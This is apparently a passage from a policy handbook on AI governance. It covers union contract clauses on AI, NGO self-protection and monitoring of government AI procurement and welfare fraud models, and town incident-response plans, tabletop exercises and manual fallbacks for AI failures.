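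Contract clauses on AI differ mainly in what an employer can still do when the union objects. The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps a public inventory of union agreements on technology, and Nonprofit Quarterly found nearly 100 AI provisions in it. One comes from the Associated Press's agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The table adds examples from other contracts and one draft. Its first five types of clause run roughly from weakest to strongest, and severance and review clauses can accompany any of them.

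| Clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Politico: 60 days before an AI tool that would materially affect jobs | Introduce the tool when the period ends |
| Information | Hollywood studios: tell writers when material handed to them contains AI output | Keep using AI and disclose it |
| Consultation | ZeniMax: bargain over the effects of AI if the union asks | Usually go ahead if the talks fail |
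| Consent | Screen actors: no AI replica in an actor's place without that actor's agreement | Hire an actor who agrees |
| Limit on replacement | Associated Press: generative AI in news production "only with the direct involvement and oversight of employees" | Have fewer employees oversee more output |
| Retraining and severance | UNITE HERE, a hospitality union: severance pay and extended layoff terms | Cut the jobs and pay the agreed amount |
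| Review | Draft for San José city staff: a joint committee examines AI and monitoring tools | Ignore the committee, unless its decisions are binding |

A notice clause is most useful when it applies before the employer has chosen a product. *Shaping work and technology* describes an older agreement that required managers to inform the works council, an elected staff body, before starting serious talks with computer vendors. Many newer clauses instead require notice a set time before launch, when the employer may already have signed a contract for several years. Model wording from the teachers' union ISEA (2026) for Iowa school staff starts the notice period when the employer intends to propose a technology, and lets each local union fill in the number of days. It also has a joint group evaluate products for reliability, privacy, cost and effects on the workforce.

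Some discussion clauses give a union almost nothing. Under Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university may use AI "in its sole discretion" and the union may raise concerns at a committee. Such a clause could leave the union worse off than having no clause if the union thereby gives up bargaining rights the law would otherwise provide.

Limits on replacing workers can fail if they cover only layoffs caused entirely by AI. A draft published by the City of San José, which the city has not agreed to, forbids laying anyone off "solely as a result of" AI or automation. An employer could almost always name a second reason, such as a budget cut, and the union would then face the same problem of proof that made Trade Adjustment Assistance so inconsistent. A clause that bars layoffs for any reason in a department for 12 months after a new tool arrives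 is easier to enforce. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change* (2026), a proposal from IFPTE Local 21, one of the city's unions, has the broader aim of preserving the work that union members do.

A ban on layoffs would also not cover the most common effect in the 2026 data, which was that employers hired fewer young people. To address this, a union can ask for a monthly list of vacancies the employer has cancelled, or for a minimum number of trainees. Retraining programmes have a mixed record, so a retraining clause should promise paid training for a named vacancy.

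### Politico and the cost of enforcement

Journalists at Politico, a US news company, ratified their first union contract in 2024. It required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then launched two tools without following these steps. One posted live summaries of political events on the homepage, and the other wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. Both made factual errors that no editor had checked.

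The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). After months of further talks, POLITICO agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). Both accounts come from the winning side, but the company's decision to give up both tools supports them.

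Enforcing a 60-day notice period took 15 months, and the ruling did not restore the chance to bargain beforehand. A union negotiating now could ask that a disputed tool stay switched off until an arbitrator rules. The journalists also had an unusual advantage because the tools' mistakes appeared in public next to their own work, whereas staff may never see the output of a program that ranks job applicants.

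### The Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America won its first AI terms after a strike of almost five months in 2023. Studios may not require writers to use AI or treat AI output as source material, which would reduce a writer's credit and pay. Michigan Public (2023) reports that members approved the contract with 99% of the vote.

The 2026 renewal kept these protections and added one. A studio must now give the guild written notice if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The summary by the WGA (2026) mentions neither a veto nor guaranteed payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the summary "fairly light" on AI.

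Money probably explains part of this. The guild made its health fund a priority in the talks and won contributions projected at $321 million or more, so a stronger AI clause would have competed with members' medical cover. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

The new contract runs until May 2030. At the pace the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double at least six times before then. A union signing a contract this long should seek a clause that reopens the AI terms every year, or when a chosen indicator reaches a set level.

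### ZeniMax and Microsoft

Testers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, reached a tentative agreement on AI while negotiating their first contract. ZeniMax committed to AI that adds to what people can do, and agreed to notify the union when AI may affect members' work and to bargain over the effects on request, according to CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025) reports that members ratified a full contract with AI protections in June 2025. More than 60 testers at Blizzard, another Microsoft studio, later also won AI rules, according to NABET-CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard*.

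The terms have spread between studios, but none of these accounts describes a case where the clause stopped or changed a tool. Microsoft had also promised to stay neutral while its game workers organised, which few employers do. In July 2025, weeks after the ZeniMax vote, Microsoft announced about 9,000 job cuts across the company, some at its game studios. A duty to bargain over AI gives a union little influence over cuts that a company attributes to something else.

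### Canada's federal unions

The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC) wants to add a sentence on AI to the contract for federal administrative staff, saying that technological change "shall be used to augment, not replace, the work performed by employees" (*PA Group*, 2026). The existing article commits both sides to encouraging new technology. The proposed sentence is easy to explain to members, but an arbitrator would have to decide when a tool that halves the time needed for a file has started to replace people.

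PSAC began negotiations in June 2025 and had no agreement by early December 2026. PSAC (2026) announced strike votes for 120,000 workers, to run from 16 November 2026 to 22 January 2027, and blamed the government's wage offer, its demands for concessions and its refusal to address workplace issues. PSAC's *PA bargaining* reports that the employer engaged for the first time since talks began during mediation in November. At the tax agency, protection against AI is one of the union's four main priorities. PSAC's *CRA bargaining* reports that two rounds of mediation there had produced no progress.

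PSAC reports that departments already use AI to detect deepfakes and sort files, and that some employees who asked for AI training did not get it. *TBS Strategy on Artificial Intelligence Falls Short of Expectations*, from a second union, PIPSC, calls for consultation at least four times a year and union seats on the government's AI advisory council. The employer would give up much less by granting these requests than by accepting a limit on replacement, and they could give the unions a say before the next contract.

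### A German works council and ChatGPT

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to bring in technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the employer pays for the kind of help Nygaard gave the metalworkers.

These rights still have gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT at its company. Employees used it in a web browser through private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did, and the court found no monitoring that would require the council's agreement. A clause should therefore cover any AI that staff use for work, including browser tools they use through private accounts.

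### Whom the clauses leave out

Unions represented 11.2% of US workers in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The share was about 36% in education but 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, and much of the work in those two fields involves text, code and figures. The NewsGuild has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions, mostly in an industry that employs few people. In Norway, 53% to 57% of employees belonged to a union over four decades, so a national agreement there reached many more workplaces.

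A union contract binds only the employer that signed it. If the island's call-centre union wins 60 days' notice of new AI tools, the foreign bank that sends the calls can still end its contract with the call centre and automate the calls at home. The union would do better to bargain for the end date of each client contract and immediate notice of any cancellation. It can also press the government for the income support law, which would protect everyone.

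To enforce limits on AI, unions need to find out when a tool is in use. Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the Berkeley center, told Nonprofit Quarterly that unions' basic concern is that employers tell them nothing about their plans, so new systems take workers by surprise. Sarah Elmaleh, who led negotiations for video game performers, said their AI protections would depend on members paying attention and reporting violations, according to an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike*.

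Little research measures whether AI clauses save jobs or improve work. Equitable Growth (2026), a US research organisation, describes how unions are dealing with automated management and surveillance as an important open question.

### Whether strict clauses slow useful tools

Employers argue that strict clauses delay tools that would help customers and staff. If an AI assistant made the island's agents 15% more productive, as one did for support agents at a software company, the call centres could save about $2.35 million a year in wages. A 60-day delay would cost them about $390,000. In a public service, a delay would make people wait longer for decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) presents AI as a way to improve services and help public servants in their work.

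The evidence that unions cause such delays is thin. Kraft and Bansler cite four Danish cases in which unions, unprepared for new technology, often tried to stop or slow it. But Danish employers could introduce any technology they chose within the law and the agreements, so these attempts do not show how long employers were delayed. In a 2003 survey of research, Naercio Menezes-Filho and John Van Reenen found that unions were associated with lower research spending in North America but generally not in Europe. They found no consensus on whether unions slow the spread of technology.

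The delay a clause causes depends on its type. A notice period adds none if it runs while the employer tests the product, as a careful buyer would anyway. The employers' objection is strongest against a veto, which could block a good tool indefinitely, but none of the contracts above gives a union a veto over AI in general. At Politico, the clause led to the removal of tools that had published errors, and the company might have avoided the dispute by giving notice.

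### A routine for a union without technical staff

Suppose 1,000 of the island's 1,500 call-centre agents belong to one union and work for four employers. The union can copy the Norwegian idea of electing one member to monitor technology, with paid time for three regular tasks.

Every three months the member sends a short survey to everyone's phone. It asks which programs people use, whether any of them suggests replies or scores their work, whether targets have changed, and which vacancies have stayed empty. Not everyone has to answer. If 20% reply, and people who use a new tool are as likely to reply as anyone else, the chance of missing a tool that 20 members use is about 1%, but the chance of missing one that three members use is about 51%.

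A survey will miss software that members cannot see, such as a program that sorts job applications, so the union sends each employer the same written request every three months. It asks for the name and supplier of each AI tool in use or under consideration, what the tool does, what data it collects about workers, who checks its output and when the employer started using it. AFSCME's *Intro to Bargaining Over AI* (2025), a set of training slides from a large US public service union, points staff to a template for such a request. US employers generally have to give a union information relevant to bargaining. Elsewhere, the union may need to write this right into its contract.

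The union keeps the answers in a register, which can be a spreadsheet with a line for each tool that lists the employer, the supplier, the date the union first heard of the tool, whether the employer gave notice, and any errors members have seen. If unions at other companies and in neighbouring countries share the register, a steward can learn what a product did elsewhere before the local employer buys it. Members' names and anything an employer disclosed in confidence should stay out of the shared copy.

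Some entries are already public. Canada's government publishes a register of where and how federal institutions use AI, and the GovAI Coalition publishes many of its suppliers' FactSheets. If members report a tool that the employer has left off its own list, the union can ask about that specific tool.

The work would take about 15 days a year: eight for the surveys, one for the requests and six for the register. At a call-centre agent's wage of $12,000 a year, they would cost about $700. The date in the register matters most when a dispute begins, because many contracts give a union only a few weeks to file a grievance after it learns of a breach.

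## How NGOs can protect themselves and watch others

A union can ask an employer which AI tools it uses, while an NGO that suspects a welfare office of using an unfair AI tool usually has to investigate from outside, often on top of its ordinary work with clients. The NGO should protect itself first, because it can't monitor anyone if it leaks its witnesses' names or runs out of money.

### Client records and donated software

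Aid workers took up AI much faster than their employers wrote rules for it. In a January 2026 survey of the sector, which drew 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries, 95.3% of respondents had used AI tools for work, but only 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026). Local organisations had the most daily users, yet only 13% of their staff reported a policy, compared with 31% at international NGOs and 39% at UN agencies. Eight months earlier, 21.8% of the 2,539 people surveyed had reported a formal policy, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *The humanitarian sector's AI paradox*.

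The surveys probably overstate how many aid workers use AI, because people chose whether to answer. They also count people rather than organisations, and some staff may not know that their organisation has a policy. Still, about 30% of respondents in 2026 were using AI agents, which makes the lack of rules more serious because an agent connected to a caseworker's mailbox can open and send files itself, while a chatbot receives only what she pastes into it.

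A charity with 12 staff and files on 800 refugees needs one page of rules that a caseworker can apply when busy. LSE (2026), a small interview study of humanitarian AI use, noted that published policies tend to leave out operational detail. The charity's page should list the approved tools, forbid staff to put names, locations or case histories into any others, bar AI agents from the client database, and name the person to tell after a mistake.

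Somebody also has to check the software the charity already has. As in city governments, AI often arrives through updates, according to *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (2026) by Access Now, an international digital rights group. The group also warns that free licences push smaller organisations into dependence on cloud companies. It says the best way to reduce the risk is for organisations to develop their own software on open-source systems with trusted outside providers, but concedes that most cannot afford this soon.

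The charity can at least work out what it would lose. If a company ended its free licences and charged $25 a month per employee, the charity would pay $3,600 a year, or 0.9% of its budget, which it could probably afford. Losing access to its case files for two weeks would do more harm, so it should test each month that it can open its offline copy without the company's software.

### Impersonation and free help

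Scammers can use AI to write to a charity's bookkeeper in the director's style, or to target its clients. The charity can protect the bookkeeper with a rule that nobody changes a supplier's bank details without calling a number already on file. Caseworkers can tell clients in person what the charity never asks for by message, such as fees, passport photos or PINs.

Groups that face more determined attackers can get free expert help. Access Now runs a helpline for activists, journalists and civil society organisations, and helped more than 3,000 people in 2023, according to Access Now's *Digital Security*. Its staff review an organisation's risks, help it decide what to fix first and help it solve existing problems. They also respond to attacks in progress. Access Now's *How to report an incident* lists nine languages for the helpline, including Arabic, Spanish and Filipino.

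An older description, Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline*, promises a reply within two hours, day or night. These are the group's own accounts, and the number of people helped does not show how many attacks the helpline stopped. The helpline can also investigate attacks, and in April 2026 it exposed hackers for hire who had sent individually written phishing messages to two prominent Egyptian journalists.

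A charity with access to a helpline still needs someone to install its updates. The charity should contact the helpline before an emergency, keep the helpline's details on paper and choose a contact person who speaks one of the helpline's nine languages.

### When a donor disappears

The US government, for decades the largest donor to human rights work, cut most of its foreign aid between January and March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026) describes the damage in 16 countries. Few NGOs could bridge a 90-day gap in funding, according to DGAP's *Trump's Reshuffling of US Foreign Aid Endangers Internet Freedom*. An article on ReliefWeb, the UN's information service for aid workers, forecast that about seven in ten Belarusian and Russian groups would close. Most of these groups worked in exile and could not raise money at home.

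The same cuts removed some of the security help available to NGOs. Access Now's *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* reports that some security help desks closed and others cut staff and services. The Civic Defenders Initiative, a successor to a large digital security programme for NGOs, shut down, according to Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump*. Access Now says it has never taken US government money for its programmes, and its helpline was still running in 2026. NGOs should therefore ask who pays for each free service they rely on.

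If one foreign donor provides 60% of the charity's budget, a 90-day freeze would cost the charity $60,000. It needs to save only enough to keep its core services running. If two caseworkers, the telephone and the client database cost $9,000 a month, three months would cost $27,000, which the charity could save in three years at $750 a month. Since many donors pay only for projects, the money may have to come from unrestricted gifts or from a budget line for continuity that the charity asks each donor to fund.

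The charity should also decide now what happens to the 800 files if it closes. Otherwise they may sit in a cloud account that nobody pays for or controls. A signed agreement can name a partner organisation to take over the files of clients who consent, and a person to delete the rest.

### Twenty-eight keywords

NGOs that monitor governments can start with public records, even without technical staff. *Tracing the Indonesian Government's AI Technology Procurement Track from 2021 to 2024* (Alamsyah and Razmawardhana, 2025), a study published by the digital rights nonprofit EngageMedia, searched Indonesia's procurement records for 28 keywords. These included English and Indonesian terms for AI, technical words such as "machine learning", uses such as "face recognition", and the names of products and government projects. The researchers added terms as they found new ones in the results.

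The researchers searched for the keywords in the database where ministries and national agencies announce planned purchases. They then checked a second government system to see which purchases had gone ahead, and sorted the results by buyer, type and value. Officials had planned 264 AI-related packages and completed 199 of them, worth 4.71 trillion rupiah (about $284 million). The other 65, or 24.62%, did not go ahead, and several institutions gave no clear reason.

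The study's summary describes these 65 as cancelled contracts, but its analysis shows they were planned purchases and no institution had broken a rule. The difference matters when quoting the figure, because cancelling a signed contract can be expensive, while dropping a plan may cost nothing.

| Finding | What it shows | What it cannot prove | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 completed packages worth 4.71 trillion rupiah | The rough scale of spending | That all the money went on AI | The technical specifications |
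| 65 plans dropped | Poor record-keeping at several institutions | Waste or corruption | Each institution's reason |
| Nine face recognition packages for the police, worth 606 billion rupiah | A large investment in surveillance | That the systems are accurate, unlawful or even in use | Accuracy tests and the number of wrong matches |
| 62 billion rupiah for consultants, 1.3% of the total | Little spending on outside advice | That nobody assessed the risks | Any risk assessments by the institutions' own staff |

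The keyword search may overcount AI spending. For example, the communications ministry spent about 946 billion rupiah, a fifth of the 4.71 trillion total, on cloud services for the National Data Centre, and much of what runs there may have nothing to do with AI. The search also misses local governments, free tools and AI added to existing software through updates, because it covers only national tenders and direct purchases. The true total could be higher or lower.

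Procurement records also cannot show whether a technology has harmed anyone. Alamsyah and Razmawardhana's clearest example came from press reports that police face recognition had wrongly identified two people after an assault in 2022. The purchase records then showed how much the police had invested in the technology.

A false alarm can spread quickly when people treat a record as proof. An Indonesian engineer built Nemesis Assai, an AI tool that scans the same planning database for suspicious items. The tool flagged 22 billion rupiah for cleaning a mosque, and the figure went viral. West Java's governor then opened the contract data, which showed that the money was for managing a large complex, according to the Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's Nemesis AI watchdog cries wolf*. The tool had access only to plans, so it could not be used to check whether officials had spent the money.

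Indonesia Corruption Watch, an NGO, used similar data more carefully. Its website showed that seven of the ten riskiest tenders in Jakarta in 2014 belonged to one project, which supplied generators to schools. The group tipped off the governor, who reported the case, and in 2015 police arrested two officials and two councillors, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Opentender.net, the site helping Indonesians spot shady government spending*.

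A small NGO could start by searching a procurement database for ten keywords in its own language and the names of products that neighbouring governments have bought. It should save a copy of each record, because web pages change, and send its findings to the buyer for comment before publishing them. Where no procurement database exists, council minutes, budgets and freedom of information requests can provide some of the same facts, though more slowly.

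### A Swedish system stops and a Danish one continues

Sweden's social insurance agency had used machine learning since 2013 to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, examined the system with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and support from Amnesty International. Lighthouse Reports said the agency refused to release basic statistics and withheld information it had already published in its annual reports.

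In November 2024 the journalists reported that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. Amnesty International called for an immediate end to the system that month in *Sweden* (2024). The agency replied that the system complied fully with Swedish law. In June 2025 the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how the agency selected parents for checks on a benefit for those caring for sick children. On 5 September the agency answered that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November because the practice had ended.

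Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) credits the published investigation and IMY's inquiry with the shutdown. But the agency said in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* that it had stopped using the model to check whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data directly from employers. Though both accounts may be partly right, the system had run for 12 years and stopped within weeks of a regulator's questions, so the pressure probably mattered. IMY never ruled on whether the model was lawful, so the people the model had flagged got no finding they could use, and no ruling prevents the agency from bringing it back.

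In Denmark, Amnesty spent more than two years investigating the fraud detection models of the agency that pays most social benefits. In November 2024, the same month as the Swedish investigation, it published its conclusion that the models threatened claimants' privacy and equal treatment. It asked the agency to stop using them until someone had established whether the AI Act's ban on social scoring applied. According to Computer Weekly, the agency rejected the view that its system probably fell under the ban but did not explain why. In June 2026 Amnesty still described the models as in use.

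The difference may be that in Sweden a regulator with the power to demand answers took up the findings, and the agency had other data to check claims with. The quality of the research does not obviously explain it. Two cases are too few to prove that these factors were decisive, but an NGO can act on both. It can send its evidence to the regulator on the day it publishes, with a list of questions that only the regulator can make the agency answer, and it can suggest another way to check claims.

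Courts can provide the ruling that the Swedish case lacked. In Buenos Aires, an NGO sued over a face recognition system meant to find fugitives. City police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people. A judge found the system's use unconstitutional in September 2022, and an appeals court agreed in April 2023, according to CELS (2023), an Argentine human rights group. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that the system was still off in early 2024 because the parties had not agreed on how to audit it.

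A lawsuit can also bring out documents even if it doesn't stop the practice it challenges. In France, 25 organisations have challenged the family benefits agency's risk scores. They obtained an internal study that acknowledged discriminatory effects, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups in the case. An agency's own admission is stronger evidence than a campaigner's analysis. The agency published its code in January 2026 but began using a new version of the scoring system that month.

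### Whose list of incidents

EngageMedia also keeps a list of harms from AI and other new technologies in Indonesia. Its *2022-2024 Media Monitoring* explains that the cases come from the news, social media and direct reports. EngageMedia's *2025 is Indonesia's Year of AI-ing Dangerously* lists 74 cases for 2025, almost four times the previous count. Some of the increase may come from wider news coverage or a more thorough search, so the list is better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how fast they are growing.

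An NGO should keep its own record of incidents when the people affected come to it in person and the harm never reaches the news. A housing charity may be the only organisation to notice that ten families lost their benefits in the same week after a software change. It can ask each family for documents and permission, then take the cases to an ombudsman or a lawyer. International incident databases depend heavily on published reports, so they would probably miss this pattern.

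Reporting to an existing database makes more sense when the incident is already public, the product is in use in many countries, or the NGO has nobody to maintain its own list. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Kenya may do the same in Peru, and a researcher can only notice this if both cases are in one place. An NGO can also keep the full file itself and send the database a version without identifying details. Removing the name may not be enough, since a date, a village and a nationality can together identify one family.

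### Money from AI companies

An NGO that takes money from an AI company can lose its independence even if the company never tells it what to do. If the company provides a fifth of the budget, staff may choose to investigate someone else, and readers may doubt an honest report that clears the company. Amnesty avoids much of this by relying mainly on members and individual donors, but it has ten million supporters, and a charity with 12 staff cannot raise money the same way. If such a charity refused all company money, it might be unable to pay for its own security.

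The charity could accept money for staff training or security keys but refuse it for monitoring the donor, its competitors or the public bodies that use the donor's products. It should check whose model each product runs on, because a local supplier's benefits software may contain the donor's AI. It should also publish every gift, including its free licences, which are worth $3,600 a year. A limit of 10% of income from any one company would cap the loss at $40,000 if the company withdrew after a critical report.

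Government funding creates the same conflict for an NGO that monitors a ministry, so the rules should cover government grants too. Each grant agreement should let the NGO publish without the donor's approval. The NGO can still let the donor check its factual claims before publication, as it would with anyone else it investigates.

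## Incident plans, rehearsals and working without the system

When a housing charity reports that ten families lost their benefits in the same week, somebody at the town hall has to decide whether to stop the software that may have caused it. If nobody knows whose decision that is, the families wait while officials find out. A town can avoid this delay by writing a short incident plan.

### What to decide beforehand

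The plan should name the person who declares an incident. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, which is the GovAI Coalition's template, lets staff, contractors and residents report a problem and has a team lead decide whether it calls for a response. Its threshold is low enough to include alleged harm and near misses. The lead needs a deputy to handle incidents during holidays.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch the system off. The template lets the response team contain the damage, but mentions pausing the system only in its fourth phase, alongside the search for the cause, which may be too late. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends deciding before a system goes into use what to do with it during that time. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, from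 the US state's data office, gives this power to the system's owner, who should, if possible, stop the system within an hour when it is causing material harm.

The owner may hesitate to stop the system, since doing so creates work and means admitting a mistake. A town could let either the owner or the incident lead stop it alone, but require both to agree before restarting it. The plan should also explain how to stop it, with the login, the supplier's emergency number and the bank's deadline for requests to hold a payment.

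The town should keep a printed copy of its incident contact list, as the template advises, in case its computers fail. The list should include the supplier, the bank, the insurer, the police, the data protection authority and the spokesperson. The town should make the first call itself, even if the contract requires the supplier to report incidents.

Virginia's template has a useful checklist of what to tell the people affected: what happened, what personal information was involved, what the agency is doing, what rights they have, whom to contact and how to protect themselves. It allows 48 hours to notify people when wrong information from an AI system has affected decisions about them. But staff with missing wages need to hear the same day, before their rent is due.

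Before normal service returns, staff following the template test and approve the system, then check that no problem remains. For the test, a town can rerun the past cases it used when buying the system. It also has to repair any harm the incident caused. Virginia gives agencies ten working days to correct the records and reverse wrong decisions where needed.

### What a town of 20,000 can drop

The template suits a city with separate offices for technology, security, privacy and public relations. For its most serious incidents, it lists 11 offices or groups that may manage the response. A town of 20,000 might have four people who could do so. Even the City of San José lists only three contacts in its completed version, and two of them are cybersecurity addresses.

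The town can do without a separate AI response team and its charter. The GovAI Coalition says agencies may add the template to an existing cybersecurity or privacy plan. The town can also replace the three response levels with one question: could this incident affect anyone's money, health, home or legal rights? If so, the lead calls everyone on the list; otherwise, the service manager handles and records it.

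A paper form can replace the incident database. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has fields for when staff discovered the problem, which system and version was involved, and how many people it affected. The town can leave detailed evidence procedures, such as signing for each item that changes hands, to the police or an outside specialist, provided staff know not to delete anything. It should keep the paper contact list, the backup arrangements, the test before restarting and the yearly exercise. The plan should fit on two pages, plus a card for each person listing their first three actions.

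### A two-hour exercise on wrong payments

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency using their real plan. A facilitator moves the discussion along with "injects", which are prepared messages, such as emails or news reports, that participants have not seen before.

Suppose the town has 160 employees and pays them in three batches, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The payroll supplier's AI agent starts confusing full-time and part-time contracts. By Wednesday it has underpaid 30 people by €400 each and overpaid 15 people by €800 each. The underpayments and overpayments each come to €12,000, so a finance head who checks only the total will notice nothing.

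The town manager, finance head, payroll clerk, IT technician, spokesperson and a staff representative take part. A facilitator runs the session and another colleague takes notes.

| Minutes | What participants learn | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The rules, and a paper copy of the plan | Who is absent today, and who would act for them? |
| 10–30 | Monday: a care worker's pay is €400 short. The supplier reports no fault. | Is one complaint an incident? Who decides? How many other payslips should the clerk check? |
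| 30–55 | Tuesday: six more people complain, one about getting €800 too much. The last batch leaves at nine tomorrow. | Who may stop the agent, and how? Can the bank hold the batch? What if the finance head is on a flight? |
| 55–80 | Wednesday: the batch has gone. The supplier blames an update but cannot say whom it affected. A reporter calls, and staff receive a text asking them to "confirm" their bank details. | How do 30 people get their missing pay today? Who speaks to staff and to the reporter? How can staff tell that the text is false? |
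| 80–100 | Thursday: the supplier says it has repaired the agent. | What must it pass before it pays anyone again? Who approves that? How can the town recover €12,000 without leaving anyone short? |
| 100–120 | The exercise is over. | What did nobody know? Who will fix it, and by when? |

If the group stops the agent on Monday, the facilitator notes the success, then tells them the supplier did not answer the telephone and continues. Participants should demonstrate their answers where they can. For example, if someone says the bank's emergency number is on the list, they should find it and read it out. The facilitator should not supply missing answers, because the town needs to find the gaps.

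Thirty manual bank transfers at five minutes each take two and a half hours, so if each needs two signatures, both signatories must be available well before the bank's deadline.

The scenario uses an error rather than an attack because errors cause many AI incidents. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly known AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker, although these predate companies' wide use of AI agents. Including eight hours of preparation, the exercise takes 24 hours of staff time, which costs €720 at €30 an hour.

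### Whether exercises improve the response

The best evidence on rehearsals comes from a real emergency. In March 2017 health services in Manchester held a one-day tabletop exercise and, a week later, a real-time simulation with invented casualties. That May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21.

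The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not, with an average rating of 3.61 against 3.06, but they did not rate their own performance significantly higher. Of the 28 who had attended the real-time simulation, 24 said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended the tabletop exercise.

Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence strong and objective, but that overstates a voluntary survey in which people judged themselves. The lack of a difference in performance between trained and untrained staff is not decisive either, because trained staff guided untrained colleagues on the night. The interviews are more persuasive where they describe specific changes. Hospitals had found and fixed problems with blood supplies, and managers used a new plan for distributing casualties because the exercises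 had given them confidence in it. One responder panicked for a few minutes before finding an action card, which is a good argument for the town's one-page cards.

Few other studies follow people into a real emergency. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of tabletop exercises for ambulance and disaster work. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned, but only two examined later behaviour, one of them the Manchester study. The only randomised trial, with 83 paramedic students, did not follow them into real work.

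Research on cyber exercises is weaker. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers. Six evaluated the exercise itself, and none of those six reported using specific research methods. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly hold exercises are 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber incident. For example, if 10% of organisations without regular exercises had an incident in a year, 8.7% of those with them would. Marsh is an insurance broker and sells advice on such risks. Organisations that hold exercises probably also take more care with updates and passwords. That would explain much of the difference, since rehearsing the response to a break-in does little to prevent one.

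No study shows that a two-hour tabletop exercise helps a town handle an AI failure better, but it costs €720 and can reveal a wrong telephone number or a missing deputy, which the town can fix the same week. The Manchester results suggest adding some real practice, such as making a test transfer or asking the bank to hold a dummy payment.

### Working by hand

A town needs a manual fallback for any service whose loss would seriously harm people before the supplier could restore it. It can start with the services that scored 3 for exposure in its exposure check. The times below are examples, and the people who run each service should replace them with their own.

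| Service | When waiting does serious harm | Fallback | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care visits | Within hours | Printed list of clients, medicines and visits | Half a day each month |
| Payroll | Two or three days after payday | The bank repeats last month's file; the clerk corrects it later | Every three months |
| Housing benefit | About a month | Clerks decide claims themselves | One claim in ten, all year |
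| Website chatbot | Probably never | Telephone | None needed |

The fallback should also work for more than a month, since Costa Rica's outage lasted two. Last month's payroll file works well once, but becomes less accurate as people join, leave or change their hours. If calculating a payslip by hand takes 15 minutes, a clerk needs 40 hours a month, a full working week, to do it for 160 employees. The town should work out beforehand which of the clerk's other duties can wait.

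People lose skills they don't use. In a 1998 review of 53 articles, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that the loss grew with time and was greater for tasks requiring thought and accuracy than for physical ones. Calculating a benefit requires both, so a clerk may still remember how to fill in the form but forget how to treat a claimant with two part-time jobs.

Working with AI may weaken people's skill at a task even if they keep practising it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The 2025 study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Benefit clerks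 who mostly approve an AI system's recommendations could lose some of their judgement in the same way.

An office also loses skills when people leave. If 15% of clerks leave each year and their replacements learn only the new system, after three years about 61% of the staff will have ever done the work by hand. The paper forms also go out of date, and staff throw away the old rate tables.

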